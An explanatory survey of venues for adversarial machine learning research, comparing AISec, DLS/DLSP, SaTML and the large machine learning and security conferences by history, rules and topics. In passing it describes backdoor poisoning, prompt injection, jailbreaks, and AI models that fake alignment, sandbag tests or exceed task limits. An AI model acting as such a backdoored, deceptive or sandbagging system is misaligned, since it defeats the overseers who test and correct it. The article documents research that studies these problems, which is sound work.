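# AISec, DLS, SaTML and the other venues for adversarial machine learning

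## Adversarial machine learning and what AISec does

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks meant to make learning systems fail or leak information, and of defenses against those attacks. AISec is a yearly workshop on artificial intelligence and security, held alongside the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). The IEEE runs the Deep Learning and Security Workshop (DLS) and, since 2023, the Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). Much of the same research goes to the large general conferences on machine learning and on computer security.

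### The attacks

A learned model gets its behavior from data, so an attacker can often make it fail without finding any mistake in its code.

In an evasion attack, the model is already trained and the attacker alters only the input. If a model f classifies an image x correctly, the attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than some limit ε, that makes f(x + δ) a different answer. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and if ε is small enough, a person sees no difference. Biggio (2022), in *AI Security*, shows a picture that a model labels "school bus" with 94% confidence before the perturbation and "ostrich" with 97% confidence after it.

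Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data. Often the aim is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The trigger can be subtle. At the 17th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec 2024), Coen Schoof and colleagues used the emotional tone of a voice to set off a backdoor in systems that identify speakers.

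A privacy attack extracts information from a model without stopping it from working. In membership inference, for example, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Joshua Ward and colleagues combined several membership inference attacks against models that generate tables of data, in a paper for AISec 2025, the *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security*.

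Prompt injection is the newest of these and needs the least mathematics. A language model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in the data, such as a web page or email the model has to summarize. At the same 2025 workshop, Alberto Castagnaro and colleagues attacked the software that loads documents into retrieval systems, in which a model looks up files before it answers.

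All four attacks belong to the security of AI, where the AI system is the thing to protect. AI for security uses AI as a tool to protect something else. The best paper of AISec 2025, by Luca Pajola and colleagues, was of this second kind and dealt with detecting phishing emails. The two fields overlap when someone wants to defeat the tool. Malware writers want to evade malware detectors, for example, so anyone who builds a detector with machine learning ends up doing adversarial machine learning too.

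Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher now at Anthropic, compiled a list of papers on adversarial machine learning that reached 13,697 entries. A continuation hosted by Waseda University added 2,806 more from arXiv, the server where researchers post preprints, between September 15, 2025 and September 1, 2026, or about eight a day. A classifier picks these entries and, judging by the continuation's description, no person checks each one. The classifier was trained on Carlini's list and scores each new paper by its words, and the continuation shows every paper that scores 40% or more. It did almost perfectly on papers held back from its training, but the low threshold lets in papers on related topics. The entries for August 2026 include a paper on catching database attacks with a web firewall (73%) and one on recognizing machine-written Hindi, Telugu and Tamil (71%), neither of which sounds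 like an attack on a model. So 2,806 is best read as an estimate of the field's size.

### Conferences, workshops and archival papers

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences rather than in journals, unlike researchers in most other sciences. Authors submit a full paper by a fixed deadline. A program committee, the group of researchers who review a venue's submissions, accepts or rejects it, usually within a few months. Accepted papers appear in the conference proceedings, and the authors travel to the conference to present them.

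A co-located workshop is a small meeting, usually one day long, held alongside a larger conference, whose attendees can add a day on a narrower subject. ACM CCS's *Co-located and Sponsor Events* (2025) lists about twenty of these around that year's conference in Taipei, roughly half on the day before the main program and half on the day after. AISec was one of them, and it competed for the same audience with workshops on large AI systems, deepfakes and human-centered AI privacy.

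Some workshops are archival, meaning that they publish papers in formal proceedings and authors cannot then publish the same work at another archival venue. Authors who present at a non-archival workshop can still submit the work elsewhere. Some organizers offer both options. For RAISE's *Workshop on Real-world AI Security and Engineering for Cybersecurity Systems* (2026), held with the European security conference ESORICS, authors could submit full papers of up to 12 pages for the Springer proceedings or non-archival work of up to 6 pages, including work already published or under review elsewhere. DeMeSSAI, another workshop in the area, has no formal proceedings, and its organizers welcome papers that have already been published.

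AISec is archival, so its papers go into the ACM's proceedings. An archival workshop paper is a finished, citable publication, which matters a good deal to a doctoral student, but its author can't publish the same result as new work elsewhere. Someone who thinks a paper could get into CCS itself therefore has a reason to try there first, and someone who only wants early comments is better off at a non-archival meeting.

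### AISec since 2008

AISec first met on October 27, 2008 in Alexandria, Virginia, alongside that year's CCS, and has met with CCS every year since. Dirk Balfanz and Jessica Staddon edited the proceedings of the first two editions, according to *Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence (AISec)* in the computer science bibliography dblp. The workshop's full name put "Security" before "Artificial Intelligence" through 2012 and has matched the order of the abbreviation since 2013. NGEN-AI's *International Workshop on Security for AI Systems and AI for Systems Security* (2026), in Trento, and Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Applied and Integrated Security also use the name AISEC, but both are unrelated to this workshop.

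A workshop's chairs normally edit its proceedings. Maura Pintor, Xinyun Chen and Matthew Jagielski edited AISec's 2024 proceedings. According to rankdblp, Pintor, Jagielski and Ruoxi Jia wrote the summary of the 2025 workshop in the CCS proceedings. Since 2021, each year's team of three has included at least one member from the year before.

AISec's program included attacks on machine learning from the first workshop in 2008, when Marco Barreno and seven colleagues contributed "Open problems in the security of learning", which dblp lists as a position paper. Two of those colleagues, Blaine Nelson and Benjamin Rubinstein, later edited AISec proceedings. They also co-wrote "Adversarial Machine Learning", a five-author paper led by Ling Huang, for AISec 2011. It classified attacks by what the attacker can influence, what kind of harm results and how narrowly the attacker aims. In 2017 Carlini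 and David Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples and showed at AISec that an attacker who knew about them could bypass them all. At the 2023 workshop, Kai Greshake and colleagues presented their work on indirect prompt injection, which showed that an attacker can steer a language model without ever talking to it, by planting text that it will later retrieve.

Those papers are slightly unrepresentative of a typical program, at least in the earlier years. In their welcome to the 2016 proceedings (ACM, 2016), the organizers reported accepting 12 of 38 submissions (32%), a record number of submissions at the time. Most of the twelve applied machine learning to a security or privacy problem, such as finding malware in encrypted traffic, checking Android apps, or linking a user's browsing sessions. Two more were about learning without exposing private data. Only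 "Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks" was clearly focused on protecting a classifier from an attacker.

AISec lists 18 papers for 2024. Nine are in a session on machine learning security, and four of those concern backdoors. No 2025 title contains the word "backdoor", but five of that year's 24 papers have prompt injection or jailbreaks in the title (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse). These numbers are small enough that a few authors choosing another venue could change them. Still, the shift fits what happened outside AISec, where language models became the systems that people most wanted to attack.

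### The 2026 edition

AISec's *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2026) met in The Hague on November 15, the first day of ACM CCS (2026), which was scheduled to run through November 19. The organizers split the day between the two kinds of research, with 15 papers on AI for security and privacy in the morning and 24 on the security and privacy of AI in the afternoon. Every paper had a poster, and four from each half also had a ten-minute spotlight talk. The program committee had about 140 members, mostly from universities, with a fair number from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA.

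The total of 39 papers is well over half as many again as in 2025, and more than twice the figure for 2024. Several of the rules changed as well:

| | AISec 2025 | AISec 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Place and date | Taipei, October 17 | The Hague, November 15 |
| Papers listed | 24 | 39 |
| Keynotes and spotlights | 3 and 4 | 2 and 8 |
| Submission deadline | July 3 (extended from June 20) | July 24 |
| Decision | August 10 | September 9 |
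| Paper types | research, position, systematization | the same, plus benchmark |
| Statement on AI use | not required | required of authors and reviewers |
| Prizes | one best paper, which the reviewers choose | two distinguished papers, which the chairs and steering committee choose from the spotlights |

Reviewing is quick by academic standards. In 2026, authors waited less than seven weeks for a decision. The length limit remained 10 double-column pages, or 12 with bibliography and appendices. One author has to attend and present the paper for it to appear in the proceedings.

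Besides research papers, there are position or open-problem papers, which argue for a new perspective or criticize earlier work, and systematization-of-knowledge papers, or SoKs, which organize and assess existing research. According to USENIX (2026), which runs another of the leading security conferences, an SoK must go beyond an ordinary survey by analyzing existing approaches and finding their gaps, and it may include new experiments that replicate and compare them. The new fourth type, the benchmark paper, proposes a test on which others can measure attacks, defenses or models. Authors must share the benchmark when they submit, and the organizers reject the paper if the link does not work. For the other types, sharing code or data is only encouraged.

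The 2026 call also states that all four types are archival. The 2025 call mentioned the ban on overlapping publication only in its line on position papers, although all accepted papers appeared in the proceedings that year too.

The statement on AI use goes at the very end of a paper and does not count toward the page limit. Authors may use language models to write code, generate data or help with the prose, but they must declare it. Authors who used no AI tools must declare that too. Reviewers must also make a declaration, and the organizers warn them that pasting any part of a submission into an AI tool may break the confidentiality of peer review. Other workshops have different policies. DeMeSSAI's organizers, for example, forbid both authors and reviewers to use generative AI.

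The largest change is in the list of topics. Earlier calls had one line on AI safety, "Safety and ethical issues of Generative AI". The 2026 call lists ten topics under "AI Safety and Trustworthiness". They include dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help with something like a serious cyberattack, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people can no longer easily check. Another is deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well during training but its actual aims are different, which is paired with sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test.

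Deceptive alignment broadens the subject of adversarial machine learning, which assumes a human attacker who perturbs the image or poisons the data. With deceptive alignment there may be no such attacker, and the possible opponent is the model. Some security practices still apply, such as testing against the worst case instead of the average one, but researchers who work on malware detection and those who work on sandbagging do not obviously share methods or literature.

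The papers that won prizes in 2026 reflect the shift toward safety topics only slightly. Kobe Sauwens and colleagues won the award for security of AI with a study of data leaking from guardrails and from automated jailbreak tools. The runner-up, by Debeshee Das and colleagues, is a benchmark for attacks that persist in an AI agent's memory. Both are recognizably adversarial machine learning. ScopeBench, by Shane Caldwell and colleagues, comes closest to the safety topics because it tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment when they have a goal that gives them reason to exceed those limits. The organizers named it runner-up in the other half of the program, AI for security.

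That morning session had other odd fits. Boris Köpf of Microsoft gave the keynote, on a way to keep AI agents from leaking data or obeying planted instructions. Each piece of data carries labels for how secret and how trustworthy it is, the system tracks the labels as the agent works, and fixed rules decide where the data may go and what it may influence. The talk was about protecting the agent, so by the usual definition it belonged in the afternoon. The morning's winning paper is even harder to place. Dario Pasquini had presented a prompt injection attack at AISec 2024. In this paper, he, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese use prompt injection to defend against intruders who have a language model do their hacking.

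## AISec compared with the Deep Learning and Security Workshop and SaTML

AISec's closest counterparts are both IEEE events. The Deep Learning and Security Workshop (DLS), like AISec, is a one-day workshop held alongside a large security conference. Its host is the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P). SaTML is a standalone three-day conference.

### DLS, later DLSP

DLS first met on May 24, 2018, ten years after AISec, and was popular from the start. *IEEE Computer Society Symposium on Security and Privacy Workshops Report 2018*, by the workshops chair, Ciocarlie (2018), gives rough attendance figures of 153 for DLS and 160 for the other five S&P workshops combined.

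The organizers of IEEE's *1st Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2018) mainly had AI for security in mind. Their call addressed researchers who wanted to apply deep learning to problems such as malware and phishing, and only one of its seven research questions concerned learning in the presence of an adversary. Judging by their titles, though, about twelve of the 21 papers used learning to detect or find something, but about nine dealt with attacks on learning systems or defenses against them. The best paper was one of the nine, an attack by Carlini and Wagner on speech-to-text software. Two of the three keynotes were also about adversarial examples.

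By 2019 the DLS organizers had rewritten the workshop's aim. IEEE wrote on the page for that year's edition that the workshop would bring together "two complementary views", deep learning as a tool for security and the security of deep learning. The phrase was still in the 2025 call. The description fits AISec equally well, since its organizers divided the 2026 program in the same way.

In practice, most of the workshop's papers have been about the security of deep learning rather than its use for security. At IEEE's *3rd Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2020), the session on deep learning for security had three of the eleven papers. The equivalent session had two of ten in 2023 and four of the ten full papers in 2025, though one of those four presented an attack on a method for disguising speakers' voices.

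The workshop's name changed between the 2022 and 2023 editions. IEEE (2022) listed it among the S&P workshops as "DLS: Deep Learning and Security", and IEEE (2023) listed it as the "6th Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop", or DLSP. The call for IEEE's *6th Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop* (2023) also added privacy to the second half of the workshop's aim, though it still used the old abbreviation in places. The program for the 2022 edition (IEEE, 2022) had already included an hour-long panel on privacy.

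### DLSP's two tracks

The organizers changed the submission rules more often. In 2018 they accepted full papers for the proceedings and non-archival extended abstracts of up to four pages. In 2019, 2020 and 2022 they accepted only archival papers, and the 2022 program had four. In 2023 they let authors give non-archival talks about already published work. For IEEE's *7th Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop* (2024) they brought back extended abstracts, with a limit of three pages, and offered $1,000 for the best abstract and $1,500 for the best full paper.

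IEEE's *8th Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop* (2025) kept those two tracks. Track 1 was archival, for papers of up to six pages, excluding references and appendices. AISec also accepts six-page papers, since its ten pages are a maximum, but there they compete with papers that have room for several more experiments. At DLSP every archival paper had the same six-page limit, and the organizers promised to treat papers of four, five and six pages equally, which suits someone with one result and one set of experiments to support it.

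The main difference is Track 2, which took submissions of up to three pages that the organizers posted on the workshop's website but kept out of the proceedings. The work had to be unpublished, but it could be under review elsewhere if the other venue allowed that. An author could therefore present an idea in May, get feedback, and still publish the full version at a major conference. AISec has no such option because all its paper types are archival.

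The organizers wanted forward-looking abstracts, and "Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate", a 2025 abstract by Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Carlini and Florian Tramèr, fits that description well. It would probably have been an archival position paper at AISec. Abstracts made up six of 15 contributions in 2024 and six of 16 in 2025. Without them, DLSP would have been about as large as it was in 2020.

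### No sign of DLSP in 2026

DLSP does not seem to have met in 2026, though the evidence is indirect. According to IEEE's *Call for Workshops*, the organizers of S&P 2026 were to choose up to seven workshops, all to be held on May 21, from proposals due the previous October. IEEE's workshop page for S&P 2027 lists seven workshops, plus an "affiliated" one on verifying how AI is developed, but does not list DLSP.

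That page is dated 2027 but almost certainly shows the 2026 list. It includes the 12th edition of LangSec, a workshop on software that handles untrusted input, and LangSec (2026) gives the date of that edition as May 21, 2026. It also includes ArtSec, a workshop on protecting artwork in the age of AI, and ArtSec's *Call for Papers* gives the same date. The workshop chairs and the committee that reviews proposals are also the same people as in the 2026 call. The list is therefore decent evidence about 2026 but almost none about 2027. It doesn't explain why DLSP is absent or show whether anyone proposed a ninth edition.

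One workshop on the list, SAGAI (Secure Agents for Generative Artificial Intelligence), covers some of the same topics. It focuses on AI agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can act as well as write. IEEE (2025) listed both SAGAI and DLSP at S&P 2025, so SAGAI is not a new workshop that took DLSP's place. SAGAI's submission page, *Secure Agents for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is further evidence that its organizers planned a 2026 edition.

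On the 2025 page for SAGAI, which IEEE lists as an affiliated workshop, the organizers describe looking at agents "from a system design perspective". This includes how to build the software around a model so that the whole system stays safe, and not only how to make the model harder to fool. Topics in the *Call for papers* from an earlier edition include protection against prompt injection, the cleaning of inputs and outputs, and the secure use of tools. DLSP also invited papers on prompt injection and agents in 2025, so researchers can still submit such work at S&P. AISec is the more obvious choice for a new malware detector or an attack on an image classifier, because SAGAI offers much less on these topics.

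### SaTML's founding and format

SaTML began with a call for papers that Nicolas Papernot posted to a mailing list on May 20, 2022. He and Patrick McDaniel, who both work on the security of machine learning, chaired the first program committee. Papernot (2022) wrote in *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the new conference would study the vulnerabilities of machine learning systems and help to develop a "unified, coherent scientific community" that builds trustworthy ones. The wording implies that no such community existed yet. People who worked on the same attacks were presenting them to partly different audiences at security conferences, machine learning conferences and workshops.

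SaTML first met in Raleigh, North Carolina, in February 2023. dblp's *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML)* lists the next two editions in Toronto (April 2024) and Copenhagen (April 2025), and the fourth met in Munich from March 23 to 25, 2026. Wyllie (2024), in *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*, reports that the Toronto edition published 34 papers but doesn't give the number of submissions, so there is no acceptance rate to compare with AISec's. AISec had about half as many papers that year, but by 2026 it had more papers in one day than SaTML had over three days in Toronto.

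SaTML takes research papers, systematization (SoK) papers and position papers. All can run up to 12 pages, not counting references and appendices, and position papers must have at least five. AISec accepts the same three types and, since 2026, benchmark papers. SaTML has a competition track instead. For the 2026 conference, IEEE invited competition proposals separately from papers, and the 2024 competition track was on open problems in machine learning security. Benchmark papers and competitions both get different groups to measure their attacks or defenses on the same task.

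### How SaTML reviews papers

SaTML differs most from a workshop in its reviewing. Under IEEE's published rules for the 2025 edition, each paper first gets two reviews. If the program chairs see no path to acceptance after reading them, they reject the paper early without assigning more reviewers. This saves the committee work and lets authors submit elsewhere several weeks sooner.

The remaining papers go through a discussion phase, which lasted two weeks that year. Authors exchange anonymous messages with the reviewers, correct factual mistakes in the reviews, and may edit the paper in response to comments. They can add new results if these help settle an open question. The committee can then accept the paper, sometimes on condition of small changes that a "shepherd" supervises, or reject it. It can also ask for a major revision of a limited number of papers, giving the authors a list of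 what the reviewers expect and a short time to make the changes. The same reviewers then make the final decision on the new version.

AISec does not let authors respond to reviews before the decision. Its organizers scheduled the 2026 reviews for release on the same day as the decisions, so an author whose reviewer had misread a proof could not point out the mistake in time. However, authors waited less than seven weeks for a decision from AISec and four for one from DLSP, compared with eleven for SaTML.

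SaTML also requires anyone whose paper another conference has rejected to attach the most recent reviews, unedited except to keep them anonymous, and explain what has changed since. The chairs may reject a paper without further consideration if its authors try to get around this rule, for example by changing the title. The rule makes it harder to keep submitting the same paper until a committee accepts it. But it also shows new reviewers the earlier rejection before they have made up their own minds, which seems a real disadvantage for a paper that was unlucky the first time.

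SaTML was more relaxed than AISec about AI tools, at least in its 2025 call. The organizers encouraged authors to use any suitable tool, including language models, and asked for details only where a model was integral to the method. AISec's 2026 rules require a declaration from all authors.

SaTML is fully archival, so papers already published at AISec or in DLSP's first track are not eligible. Work presented as a DLSP abstract should still have been eligible, because the abstracts were not included in the proceedings.

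### What SaTML includes and leaves out

AISec and DLSP both list spam, phishing, malware and intrusion detection, the traditional problems of AI for security, among their topics. IEEE's list of topics for SaTML 2026 includes none of these. It starts with attacks and defenses, followed by privacy and several topics that do not require an attacker.

One topic is verification. Testing can show that a particular evasion attack failed to find a small change that fools the model. A verifier tries to prove that no such change exists, which would also rule out future attacks of that kind. Another topic is forensic analysis, or working out after a failure what caused a model's output. The list puts fairness and interpretability on one line and ends with trustworthy data curation.

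SaTML differs from the workshops partly in emphasis. DLSP's 2025 call also mentioned fairness and explainability, but in a catch-all line with deepfakes and copyright. SaTML's founding call listed fairness, accountability, transparency and interpretability as four separate topics out of eleven. By 2025 accountability and transparency were no longer listed. The program in Toronto was still broad, judging by Wyllie's account. Somesh Jha spoke on the first day about watermarks for AI-generated text and images, and Deborah Raji spoke on the second about audits that hold the makers of AI systems to account. Attacks and defenses took up most of the third day.

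SaTML's *Program* (2026) covers the same range. Yizhu Wang and colleagues presented DataFilter, a defense against prompt injection that would also have fitted into AISec's afternoon program. DataFilter is a separate model that reads the user's instruction and the incoming data, then removes any planted commands before the main model sees them. In their tests, it cut the success rate of attacks to nearly zero and left the main model about as useful as before.

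A paper by Mahdi Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues addresses bias in graph neural networks and involves no attacker. These models learn from the connections between records, such as people in a social network, and can pick up bias from those connections if people mostly link to others of the same group. The researchers edited the graph before training so that its links reflected group membership less and the correct answer more. On four datasets, their model was both fairer and more accurate than the method they started from. AISec would probably struggle to find a reviewer for this paper.

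Patrick Altmeyer and colleagues come closest to showing why the two kinds of work might belong at one conference. They studied counterfactual explanations, which tell a person how the input would have to change for the model to decide differently, such as how much more a rejected loan applicant would need to earn. These are mathematically very close to adversarial examples, since both change the input to alter the model's answer, but a good explanation describes a plausible change that the person could make. The researchers trained models to give better explanations and found that the models also became more robust to attacks.

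SaTML does accept papers on AI for security, but usually ones about how reliable the machine learning is. BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026) describes a paper in which Theo Chow and colleagues identified five factors that make evaluations of Android malware classifiers unreliable. They also proposed a better way to assemble the test data, which places the paper under data curation. At DLSP a year earlier, Xingzhi Qian and colleagues shared the best paper award for LAMD, which uses language models to detect Android malware. Lorenzo Cavallaro of University College London co-wrote both papers. Two papers prove little, but the split is what one would expect from the calls for papers, since DLSP invites work on detectors.

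### "Its own home"

Papernot chaired the Toronto meeting with Carmela Troncoso. Afterwards he told Wyllie that a community that had begun at workshops and at machine learning and security conferences now had "its own home". Wyllie was his student at the time, so the interview was not hostile, but the claim can be partly checked.

AISec more than doubled its number of papers between 2024 and 2026. It should have lost papers to SaTML if SaTML had become the field's home in a strong sense. Papers on AI for security, which SaTML does not invite, do not account for this growth, because the 2026 afternoon on the security and privacy of AI alone had as many papers as the whole 2025 program. DLSP also grew alongside SaTML, from ten papers in 2023 to 16 contributions in 2025, before it disappeared from the list.

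These are counts of accepted papers, so they depend on how selective the organizers were as well as on how many people wanted to take part. AISec also presents every paper as a poster, which makes it easy to accept more. And the field has grown so quickly that SaTML could have taken a good share of the papers without AISec shrinking. The figures do show that SaTML has not left AISec without papers.

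Papernot's remark is more defensible in a weaker sense. SaTML is the only one of the three that does not depend on a host conference, and it publishes full conference papers, with up to 12 pages and a chance to respond to reviewers. In that respect it competes more with the big security and machine learning conferences than with AISec.

The table gives AISec's rules for 2026 and the 2025 rules for the other two.

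| | AISec | DLS / DLSP | SaTML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | ACM CCS | IEEE S&P | none |
| First year | 2008 | 2018 | 2023 |
| Length of meeting | one day | one day | three days |
| Page limit | 10, plus 2 for references and appendices | 6 (full papers) or 3 (abstracts), plus references and appendices | 12, plus references and appendices |
| Paper types | research, position, SoK, benchmark | full papers, extended abstracts | research, SoK, position; separate competition track |
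| Archival? | yes | full papers only | yes |
| AI for security | invited | invited | not listed, but some papers appear |
| Security of AI | invited | invited | main subject, along with fairness, interpretability and verification |
| Latest edition found | The Hague, November 2026 | San Francisco, May 2025 | Munich, March 2026 |

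## Adversarial machine learning at NeurIPS, ICML, USENIX Security and IEEE S&P

NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) cover machine learning in general, while USENIX Security and IEEE S&P cover computer security in general. All four publish work on attacking and defending models, but not in a separate track with its own call for papers and submission site. In 2026, USENIX Security and S&P instead made adversarial machine learning a topic area in the main program, while NeurIPS had neither a track nor a topic area for it.

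### Topic areas at the security conferences

USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) lists ten topic areas, including "Security of ML" and "Privacy of ML". The IEEE S&P 2026 call lists 33 topics, four of which begin with "ML": novel attacks on machine learning systems, methods for keeping those systems intact and available, methods for keeping their data private, and ways to verify their security and privacy. Adversarial machine learning researchers compete for places with cryptographers, hardware specialists and everyone else who submits.

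USENIX reserves its two areas for research on protecting the model. A paper that uses machine learning to solve a security problem must go under the area of that problem, so a new intrusion detector goes under network security. USENIX also tells authors to put a new attack on a machine-learning phishing detector under web security, even though this is adversarial machine learning. A count of "Security of ML" papers would therefore miss part of the field.

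USENIX Security and IEEE S&P each have two submission cycles a year and limit how many papers one person can submit in each cycle. When someone exceeds USENIX's limit of seven, the chairs keep the seven papers with the lowest submission numbers and drop the rest. S&P's limit is six, and if an author exceeds it, the chairs reject all of that author's papers in that cycle without review. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) and the IEEE S&P call keep these limits for 2027.

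| | USENIX Security 2026 | IEEE S&P 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Place and date | Baltimore, August 12–14 | San Francisco, May 18–20 |
| Topic areas on AI | 2 of 10 | 4 of 33 |
| Length of main text | 13 pages | 13 pages |
| Limit per author per cycle | 7 papers | 6 papers |
| Wait for a decision | about 14 weeks | about 14 weeks (first cycle) or 17 (second) |
| Changes after review | up to two weeks of supervised changes | no conditional acceptance; the committee's remaining concerns appear with the paper |
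| After a rejection | no resubmission in the same year's second cycle | no resubmission for a year |

USENIX dropped major revisions in 2026, so a paper has to be nearly finished when it is submitted to either conference. SaTML allowed some major revisions in 2025.

*Reviewing at S&P 2026*, by a member of the program committee, reports that S&P accepted 118 of 925 submissions in the first cycle and 135 of 1,070 in the second, or 12.7% of 1,995 overall. USENIX Security is similar in size. It received 2,176 valid submissions in 2024, 53% more than the previous year's record, according to USENIX (2024).

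These totals cover every topic, and it is unclear how many of the papers were about AI. The best clue comes from a comparable conference, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), where "ML/AI/LLM Security" was the largest topic among both accepted and rejected papers (NDSS, 2025).

In the 2026 USENIX Security program, the first session on the security of machine learning had eight papers. Six were on backdoors, a topic missing from AISec's 2025 titles. Chairs tend to put similar papers in one session, however, so this one may not be representative of the whole program.

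### NeurIPS and ICML

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* lists 21 subjects, from computer vision to AI for creatives, and none mentions security, privacy or attacks. The list is not exhaustive, and an author with a new attack could submit it under deep learning or general machine learning.

NeurIPS divides its tracks by type of paper rather than by subject. In 2026 it had a main track, one for evaluations and datasets, and one for position papers. A new attack would normally belong in the main track, and a benchmark for measuring attacks in the evaluations and datasets track. NeurIPS (2026) also announced a journal track, which allowed 88 papers already accepted by journals to be presented at the conference.

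AI venues publish much of the research despite the missing subject heading. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) took 16 SoK papers on AI security and privacy from USENIX Security, S&P and SaTML, sorted the works they cited into attacks and defenses, and recorded where each had appeared. AI venues accounted for 629 of the cited papers and security venues for 279. The SoK papers all came from security venues, which should, if anything, have biased the count toward security venues.

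### Workshops at the machine learning conferences

The machine learning conferences have named the subject mainly in their workshops, and the name has changed repeatedly. Papernot, Jacob Steinhardt, Matt Fredrikson, Kamalika Chaudhuri and Florian Tramèr organized NeurIPS's *Workshop on Security in Machine Learning* in 2018, the year DLS began. They argued that learning algorithms have so many weak points because their designers assumed a benign environment, in which the data a model receives in use resembles its training data, an assumption that attackers deliberately break. They also complained that most work had dealt with only a few applications and kinds of attacker. They invited speakers on formal verification, accountability and the misuse of machine learning, and hoped to chart "a path towards secure and trustworthy ML". Papernot's call for SaTML followed four years later.

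ICML's *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* workshop met in Long Beach on June 14, 2019. Papers could be up to four pages long, and authors learned the decision two weeks after the deadline. Unlike AISec, the workshop had no official proceedings, and it accepted work that was under review or had recently appeared elsewhere.

The organizers invited work on any connection between machine learning and computer security, including the detection of fake accounts. The 33 posters covered a much narrower range. Judging by their titles, none was about detecting malware, phishing or intrusions, the topics that filled most of AISec's early programs. Many were about the mathematics of robustness, such as lower bounds on what a learner can achieve against an attacker, or ways to verify a model's robustness. Others presented attacks, including one by Adam Gleave and colleagues on reinforcement learning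 models.

By 2022 ICML had a workshop called New Frontiers of Adversarial Machine Learning, where Kathrin Grosse and colleagues presented a survey of what people who build machine learning systems think about security. The survey soon prompted an argument about the whole field.

### A realistic attacker or a general method

Researchers at machine learning and security conferences may study the same attack but do not always have to justify it in the same way. USENIX Security requires a threat model, which states who the attacker is and which parts of the system they can reach. Authors must also explain how general and practical the attack is. A robustness paper must involve an attacker who deliberately tries to make the system fail. If it only shows that a model copes better with noisy data, the chairs can reject it without review. The same requirements are in USENIX's guidance for 2027. IEEE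 S&P accepts theoretical papers, but authors must make a convincing case that the results matter in practice.

Reviewers seem to enforce the written rules. *Reviewing at S&P 2026* describes one reviewer's experience with 20 papers, of which S&P accepted two. Many of the 20 reported real, previously unknown vulnerabilities, but S&P still rejected most of those, usually because they lacked a clear research question, threat model or method. One of the two accepted papers had some of the same faults, but the committee took it because the vulnerabilities were so serious. This evidence comes from a single reviewer, and most of the papers used AI to find flaws in other software.

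The NeurIPS call for papers has no comparable requirement. Its organizers ask for original research and encourage in-depth analysis of how existing methods behave and where they fail. A general method for making classifiers more robust can meet that standard even if the paper doesn't name a system that an attacker would want to break into.

Most of the long-running disagreement over adversarial example research is about whether a paper claims a security motive or claims to be basic science. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argued that anyone who claims a security motive should describe a realistic attack, ideally one that someone has already carried out on a real system. It gave spam filtering as a good example, because researchers in that field had studied real email systems and spammers. In a footnote, co-author Ian Goodfellow added that small-perturbation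 research can also be useful basic science about how deep networks work, with possible benefits for security later.

In a USENIX Security 2026 paper, Tong Liu and colleagues studied pickle, a Python file format that many people use to share models and that can run hidden code when someone opens the file. They found 22 ways of loading pickle files in five widely used frameworks, and existing scanners missed 19 of them. The best scanner missed 89% of the 133 exploitable functions they identified. They reported the problems to the vendors and received a $12,000 bounty.

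JailbreakScope, accepted at USENIX Security, could easily have been a machine learning conference paper. Zeqing He and colleagues examined which components of five language models change when a jailbreak succeeds. They found that jailbreaks strengthen the components that favor agreeing to a request and weaken those that produce refusals. The work is about attacks, but its main result is an explanation of how models behave. USENIX Security reviewers accept both kinds of work, so the difference between security and machine learning conferences is a tendency rather than a strict division.

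Zhang also found that the cited papers from security venues included 2.1 attacks for every defense, compared with 1.1 at AI venues. The ratio was 3.5 at USENIX Security and 3.0 at S&P, but 0.82 at NeurIPS and 0.84 at ICML, where defenses outnumbered attacks. Zhang says attacks are more common overall because an attack only has to work once, whereas reviewers expect a defense to hold against many attacks without making the model much worse. That does not explain the difference between venues, which may arise because machine learning reviewers value a general method or a mathematical guarantee even when nobody has deployed it, and defenses often take that form.

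These numbers cover only work cited in 16 SoK papers, and they depend heavily on the topics of those papers. In one SoK on attacks against models whose internals the attacker can't see, attacks outnumbered defenses by 34 to one. Not all AI conferences lean toward defenses. At the three main computer vision conferences, the ratio of attacks to defenses ranged from 4.6 to 17, well above the ratio at any of the security conferences.

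### "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), a position paper for the first SaTML, is the best-known study of whether this research resembles real attacks. An attacker can use a gradient to see how each small change to an input would affect the model's answer, and so choose which changes to make. Computing it directly requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have. The idea for the paper came from a research seminar in July 2022, where Grosse presented the practitioner survey and some participants from industry remarked that "real attackers guess".

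The team went through the papers that the four leading security conferences (USENIX Security, S&P, CCS and NDSS) accepted from 2019 to 2021. Of 1,549 papers, 88 were about adversarial machine learning, or just under 6%. The team then examined how those 88 treated the system and the attacker's costs:

- 78 considered only deep learning, although real products often combine it with simpler methods and hand-written rules.
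- Three gave a cost in dollars, and only for expenses. None measured the human effort involved.
- Half of the papers came with public source code.

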